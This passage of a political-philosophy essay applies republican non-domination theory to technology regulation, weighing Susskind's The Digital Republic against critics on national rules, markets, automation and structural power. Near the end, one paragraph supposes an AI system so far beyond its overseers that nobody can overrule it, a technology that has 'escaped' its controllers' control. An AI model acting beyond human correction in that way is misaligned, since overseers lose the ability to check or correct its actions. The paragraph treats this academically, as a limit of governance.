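Parsimony is more useful against governments that take broad powers for good reasons. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the extension to cover many more chatbots, which could close the gap Ofcom found with Grok. In Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*,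 the legal scholar Lorna Woods says it is normal for one act to change another, but that using such wide-ranging powers to do it is a problem.

The domination principle supports covering the chatbots, while the parsimony principle suggests that Parliament should do this itself rather than leave it to ministers. Ministers can act faster, which matters when the technology changes quickly. But a power that a minister can use without a new act needs close limits to keep it from becoming the kind of power republicans oppose.

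### National or global rules?

Hamilton also objects to relying on national regulation. Susskind describes separate national rules as "an extra burden for transnational technology companies", but Hamilton thinks they leave these companies, and the people who misuse their platforms, largely free to act with impunity. He wants more supranational institutions like the EU.

Susskind defends national rules partly because democracies disagree about speech. Denying the Holocaust is illegal in France but not in the United States. He sees no reason why American norms should govern what French people can say online, or why a European court should decide for Americans. Companies can cope with these differences, since Twitter already hid swastikas from users in Germany while Americans might still see them. He also doubts that countries will ever agree on a global law, and notes that a cynic would say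 this is why large technology companies call for one.

Susskind admits that companies might move to countries with looser rules, but thinks large markets can set standards for others. When California tightened its emission standards for cars, German manufacturers who wanted to sell there changed their products. He expects technology companies to respond similarly to standards set by the EU and the United States.

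This works less well for people outside those markets. If a company applies EU rules everywhere, Kenyans may get much better privacy, but they have no control over those rules. They are like the subjects in McBride's example, whose king must answer to guardians they did not choose. The arrangement therefore does not satisfy Susskind's democracy principle.

National regulators would also struggle to address some of Hamilton's examples. The military in Myanmar used Facebook to incite genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and X censored some posts at the request of Turkey's leaders before an election. Giving those governments more power over the platforms would have made things worse. Susskind restricts his argument to democracies with the rule of law, so Myanmar doesn't refute it, but his theory offers little to people there, who are also subject to Facebook's power.

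Britain's experience with X gives each side some support. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and assess at least 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's report (News4JAX, *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down on terrorist and hate content*, 2026). By October, Ofcom (2026) had received the first quarterly report on X's progress. So a national regulator can make a multinational company answer to it. But X promised to block the accounts of banned terrorist groups only in Britain, and the Online Safety Act's duties cover only the British side of a service. People elsewhere benefit only if X chooses to do the same for them or their own regulator requires it to.

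Susskind and Hamilton both see the EU as a useful regulator, so their views are closer than they first appear. A supranational body would have to satisfy the parsimony principle too, and citizens might find it harder to control than their own parliament. Susskind's case for national rules is strongest on speech, where democracies disagree for good reasons, and weaker on technical inspections of AI systems, which one body could carry out for many countries without imposing one country's views about speech on another.

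## Do the objections to his argument succeed?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend freedom as non-interference against republicans in general. If they are right, people are not unfree under a power that its holder reliably uses well, and step 4 of Susskind's argument fails. It also matters less who regulates technology companies if their power does not make anyone unfree.

### Power or probability?

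Carter and Kramer think that non-interference can already explain what is wrong with unaccountable power, because those who hold such power often use it, so people subject to it are more likely to suffer interference. On this view, "non-domination" is only an obscure name for being safe from interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this suspicion back to William Paley in 1785.

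Suppose two online marketplaces, Whim and Rulebook, each have 100,000 sellers and remove 1,000 of them a year. Whim's owner removes anyone he dislikes. Rulebook's managers may remove only sellers who break published rules, and sellers can appeal to an independent panel. If only the probability of interference matters, a seller who faces a 1% risk on either site is equally free on both, but republicans think she is less free on Whim.

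Carter and Kramer can explain some of this difference. Sellers on Whim may keep their risk down to 1% by flattering the owner. A seller there could then criticise him or keep her shop, but probably not both, and losing that combination of options makes her less free even on the non-interference view. But suppose Whim's owner ignores what sellers say about him, and his dislikes are as hard to predict as the accidental slips for which Rulebook removes people. Carter and Kramer then have no reason to call either seller freer.

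Republicans still have a reply to Carter and Kramer. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that protection should make interference unlikely however strongly a powerful person wants to interfere, and however likely he is to want to. Suppose Rulebook's panel reinstates 95 of every 100 sellers whom managers remove without good grounds. If the people in charge turn against an honest seller, she has a 100% chance of losing her shop on Whim and a 5% chance on Rulebook. The overall risk of wrongful removal on Whim is low only because its owner seldom turns against anyone. Carter and Kramer count his goodwill towards the seller's freedom, which republicans refuse to do. Pettit distinguishes a concern that grows with the probability of interference from one that remains as long as someone has the power to interfere.

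Most people would probably rather sell on Rulebook, but they might prefer it because it is fairer. The example therefore cannot prove that sellers on Whim lack freedom.

The objections weaken Susskind's practical case less than his theory, because owners change their minds and sell their companies. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, recounts how Elon Musk, after buying Twitter in October 2022, reinstated many banned accounts and briefly banned some journalists. A user who had estimated their risk of suspension that September would have had to estimate it again by Christmas. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer can therefore support checks on owners as insurance against a change for the worse, but only where such a change is likely enough. They would still deny that a reliably good owner makes users unfree.

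### Could a crowd dominate anyone?

Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that republican freedom is impossible, with or without technology companies. Republicans want the people to control the state, which includes being able to resist if it turns against democracy. Since the people rarely need to resist, this ability belongs to a group that has not yet organised itself. But if unorganised groups can have abilities, the customers in a café have the ability to throw out anyone who walks in. Only their self-restraint stops them, and republicans deny that a powerful person's self-restraint makes anyone else free. So everyone is dominated by the people around them, and Facebook's power over its users is not unusual.

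Lovett and Pettit reply that unorganised groups do not automatically have such abilities. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, though none could alone. Two neighbours who want to attack her still cannot do it together until each knows that the other wants to and they share a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out whether a neighbour is willing is risky, since most people would be horrified by the suggestion. The two neighbours therefore do not yet dominate her, though they might come to.

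In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, white customers might all have known that the others would help to throw out a Black customer. Lovett and Pettit accept that these customers dominated him even if they left him alone. They also think that people who are ready to resist an unconstitutional government would find it harder to gang up on one person, because the norms and civic groups that help them resist would turn others against the attempt. When the philosopher Niko Kolodny revived Simpson's argument in 2023, Pettit answered that an existing agent's power is different from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist.

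This is a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere, but it makes Carter and Kramer's view look more attractive. Lovett and Pettit consider a slave with three kindly masters, any two of whom could control him if they worked together. The masters have never discussed this but easily could. Lovett and Pettit say the slave may have good reason to fear them because of the probability that they will team up, not because they already have power over him. If probability explains his fear, Carter and Kramer can ask why it should not also explain the fear of a slave with one master.

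Simpson's argument hardly applies to companies, Susskind's main target, because a company already has managers and procedures for making decisions and does not need to find out whether its members share a wish. The argument is more relevant to online mobs. Through a hashtag, hostile strangers can discover that others share their hostility and agree on what to do, which the two neighbours in the park could not do. A platform's design can therefore help turn a harmless crowd into one that dominates people, which gives Susskind another argument for regulating platforms.

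### Can users just leave?

Unlike a slave, who cannot leave his master, a Twitter user can delete an account in minutes. If enough users leave, the company loses money, so the fear of losing them may restrain it. OpenAI, for example, brought back GPT-4o within a day of the first complaints. This objection applies to Susskind in particular because it contradicts step 3 of his argument, that users have no effective way to contest companies' power. Pettit also has to take it seriously, because he lists market competition among the things that can reduce domination.

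Hamilton gives two reasons why the option to leave does not protect people enough. First, some companies are too hard to avoid. Google collects data through email and document storage, so anyone who wanted to escape its targeted advertising would have to give up most of the internet, including what they need for work. Second, if a platform affects how its users vote, people who have left it still have to live under the politicians those users help elect.

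Leaving a platform is easy for someone who uses an app to edit photos but hard for a seller whose customers all shop on one marketplace. Owners can also make leaving harder by hiding competitors from their customers, which makes competition a weaker check on them. Under Musk, as Hoeksema notes, Twitter blocked links to Mastodon, a decentralised rival.

Hamilton's point about voters is less convincing. He admits that recent research has eased some fears about algorithms radicalising people, but replies that companies can influence society whether or not their algorithms radicalise anyone. However, if algorithms turn out to change few people's minds, companies have little of this power. A better example of a non-user is the mortgage applicant Susskind worries about. She did not choose the bank's software and has no account to delete, and the next bank may use the same software. In *Making Sense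 of Digital Domination*, Maas argues more generally that people increasingly need AI systems to exercise the basic liberties that let them function as equals in society.

Markets sometimes give users more control. Hamilton mentions the "Not Interested" button on social media and Apple's option to stop apps from tracking people, and he thinks companies have a commercial reason to offer more such controls because customers like them. Apple's option is a check on other companies, but users depend on Apple to keep it, much as Facebook's users depend on Facebook to keep the Oversight Board.

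### Do republicans have to oppose markets?

Susskind blames market individualism for much of this, whereas Pettit, the founder of the theory, is largely untroubled by markets that work well. *Freedom in the market* (Pettit, 2006) argues that republicanism justifies important limits on property and exchange but "does not cast a cold eye on commerce". Susskind may therefore have added the hostility to markets himself.

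*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) makes the opposite objection, that Pettit's theory does not justify his relaxed view of markets. It argues that if people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, then in a world full of markets most people are in the position of slaves. That would be awkward for Pettit, who wants to reform the economy rather than condemn it.

Pettit partly answers this in his work with Lovett. When millions of shoppers push up the price of bread, nobody has decided to raise it, and the shoppers do not form a single agent. A family that can no longer afford bread may suffer badly, but no one dominates it. Employers and large companies are agents, though, and Pettit accepts that they can dominate workers and consumers. His premises therefore commit him to condemning many relationships within markets, but not buying and selling as such. How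 many depends largely on how easily people can switch to another employer or seller.

Susskind can say much the same, since he can reject market individualism while leaving companies in private hands. He and Pettit would disagree only if leaving a platform became easy. Pettit could then treat competition as sufficient protection for its users. Susskind would still want the platform to reflect the community's values, but he would have to rely on his democracy principle, since the domination principle would give him little reason to intervene.

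### Can something without a will dominate?

On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate anyone, and an algorithm that scores loan applications has no will. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) conclude that republicans should welcome more automation, at least in government. They note that a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of discretion, and that courts often defer to the officer's judgement, so people depend on the officer's will even if they can complain afterwards. An automated system would apply the same rule to everybody, and nobody would need to flatter it. If it was transparent enough, people could also learn the rule in advance and plan around it.

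An obvious objection is that officials could build their own wishes into the system. Sparks and Jayaram answer that even this would be an improvement, because the officials would have to decide in general terms beforehand and could not single out the person in front of them. But they agree that many republicans would want more, so they describe an automated system that would not just carry out its makers' will. The people's representatives, or officials they delegate the job to, would introduce it. Citizens could contest its decisions, and it would give weight only to factors that everyone could accept. A bank's lending algorithm that met none of these conditions would just carry out the bankers' will.

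This does not undermine Susskind, because his target is the people who own and control the algorithm. He also wants people to be able to contest decisions, and wants democratic processes to settle which factors are acceptable. Hamilton, too, finds Sparks and Jayaram's argument compatible with the view that AI threatens republican freedom. Sparks and Jayaram do show, however, that automation can sometimes help. For example, a borrower may be freer under a published formula that she can challenge than under a loan officer who dislikes her.

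Automation also has a drawback that Sparks and Jayaram take seriously. The borrower can criticise a formula, but it makes no sense to resent it, and its designer may say that he could not have foreseen her case. They suspect that living as equals with the people who judge us involves being able to blame them. Susskind's proposal to put personal duties on senior people in the industry would at least give her someone to blame.

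AI agents that act on their own complicate this answer. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they regarded in 2022 as remote from their concerns. It is less remote now that AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as something that

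- represents how things are,
- has goals, and
- can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, guided by what it represents.

He argues that AI systems can meet these conditions, as companies do. Republicans already say that companies can dominate people, so they cannot exempt AI just because it lacks a human mind. However, Pettit adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power.

An AI agent that runs a warehouse and can cut any worker's hours as it sees fit may dominate the workers if it knows that it has this power. The company also dominates them, because it can still overrule or replace the agent, so Susskind's courts and inspectors still have someone to hold to account. To keep someone accountable, List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone else takes on the liability,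 and preferably both.

These remedies would not work if nobody could overrule the AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares this situation with an independent central bank, which legislators can monitor and whose mandate they can change. If an AI system were far more capable than the people overseeing it, the gap in ability would itself be the source of domination, and no change of mandate or officials would close it. Susskind's inspectors could use other AI systems to check the first one, but they would then depend on those systems. His argument about the people who control technology would still be sound, but it would be of little use against a technology that had escaped their control.

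### Domination without a master

Suppose a woman applies for ten jobs at ten companies. Each company uses its own recruitment software, trained on its past hiring, and all ten reject her partly because few women like her have held such jobs. No single employer decides whether she can work. She could win a case against one of them and still be unemployed. This is structural domination, and a theory in which domination requires a master may not account for it.

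Su-ming Khoo makes this complaint in a review of *The Digital Republic*, arguing that Susskind's republic would not free its citizens from the oppressive social structures that Safiya Noble has criticised in her work on racism and digital technology. Khoo also finds Susskind's distinction between Mark Zuckerberg and the idea of someone with Zuckerberg's power too neat in a world where, by Oxfam's 2019 estimate, 26 people owned as much as the poorest half of humanity. The wealth of such people gives them power in many places at once, not just through an office that the law could redesign.

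Hoeksema first discusses domination by a single master, calling Musk the "King of Twitter", and then turns to structural domination. Users voted in December 2022 that Musk should step down as head of the company, and he later gave up the job of chief executive but remained the owner. Even if someone else owned Twitter, a few companies would still own most of the digital infrastructure people need to take part in modern life. Hoeksema therefore considers democratic group ownership, digital commons and public service media, whereas Susskind would mostly leave ownership alone and regulate how owners behave.

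Some republicans have changed the theory. Dorothea Gädeke, whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss, imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but the law would punish him properly only for attacking a man. Gädeke thinks women in that society are dominated before any mugger arrives, because the social order gives them a lower standing.

Lovett and Pettit answer that republicans never ignored structures. A slaveholder's power depended on laws and customs, and on northerners who returned escaped people under the Fugitive Slave Act. Structures dominate people in a derived sense, by giving some agents power over others. Pettit adds that people can have a just complaint without an offender. If a new technology makes a worker's skills useless, perhaps nobody has wronged her, but she can still complain to the state if it could help her and does not. He warns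 that looking for people to blame can distract from rebuilding institutions.

This reply works fairly well for the woman with ten rejections. Susskind's proposed standards would apply to all ten companies, and inspectors could compare how their systems treat different groups without having to identify a wrongdoer. The reply works less well against Khoo's point about wealth. A billionaire who obeyed every rule about algorithms could still buy a newspaper, fund politicians and hire the best lobbyists. Pettit's account gives reasons to limit this kind of power, but Susskind's principles for digital technology deal with only part of it.

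Khoo goes too far, however, in describing non-domination as an idea for theorists who imagine oppression, not one used by people seeking liberation from actual domination. People with masters complained of domination long before Pettit described it in academic terms. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote in 1855 that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated", a line the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in support of the republican view. Hamilton notes that early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft used the same idea of freedom against the power of men.

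Another criticism is that the book gives too little weight to positive agency, meaning people's power to experiment with new ways of living. A law could protect users from every whim of a platform's owner and still leave them with a dull platform and no alternative. Susskind's citizens' panels would let some people help make the rules for other people's technology, but would not help them build their own. Khoo points to civic groups that did build their own, some of which formed the Association for Progressive Communications in 1990 to share communications technology for peace, social justice and the environment. Susskind could support such projects without changing his theory, since people who have alternatives are harder to dominate, but he would need more than the principle of non-domination to decide which projects were worth building.
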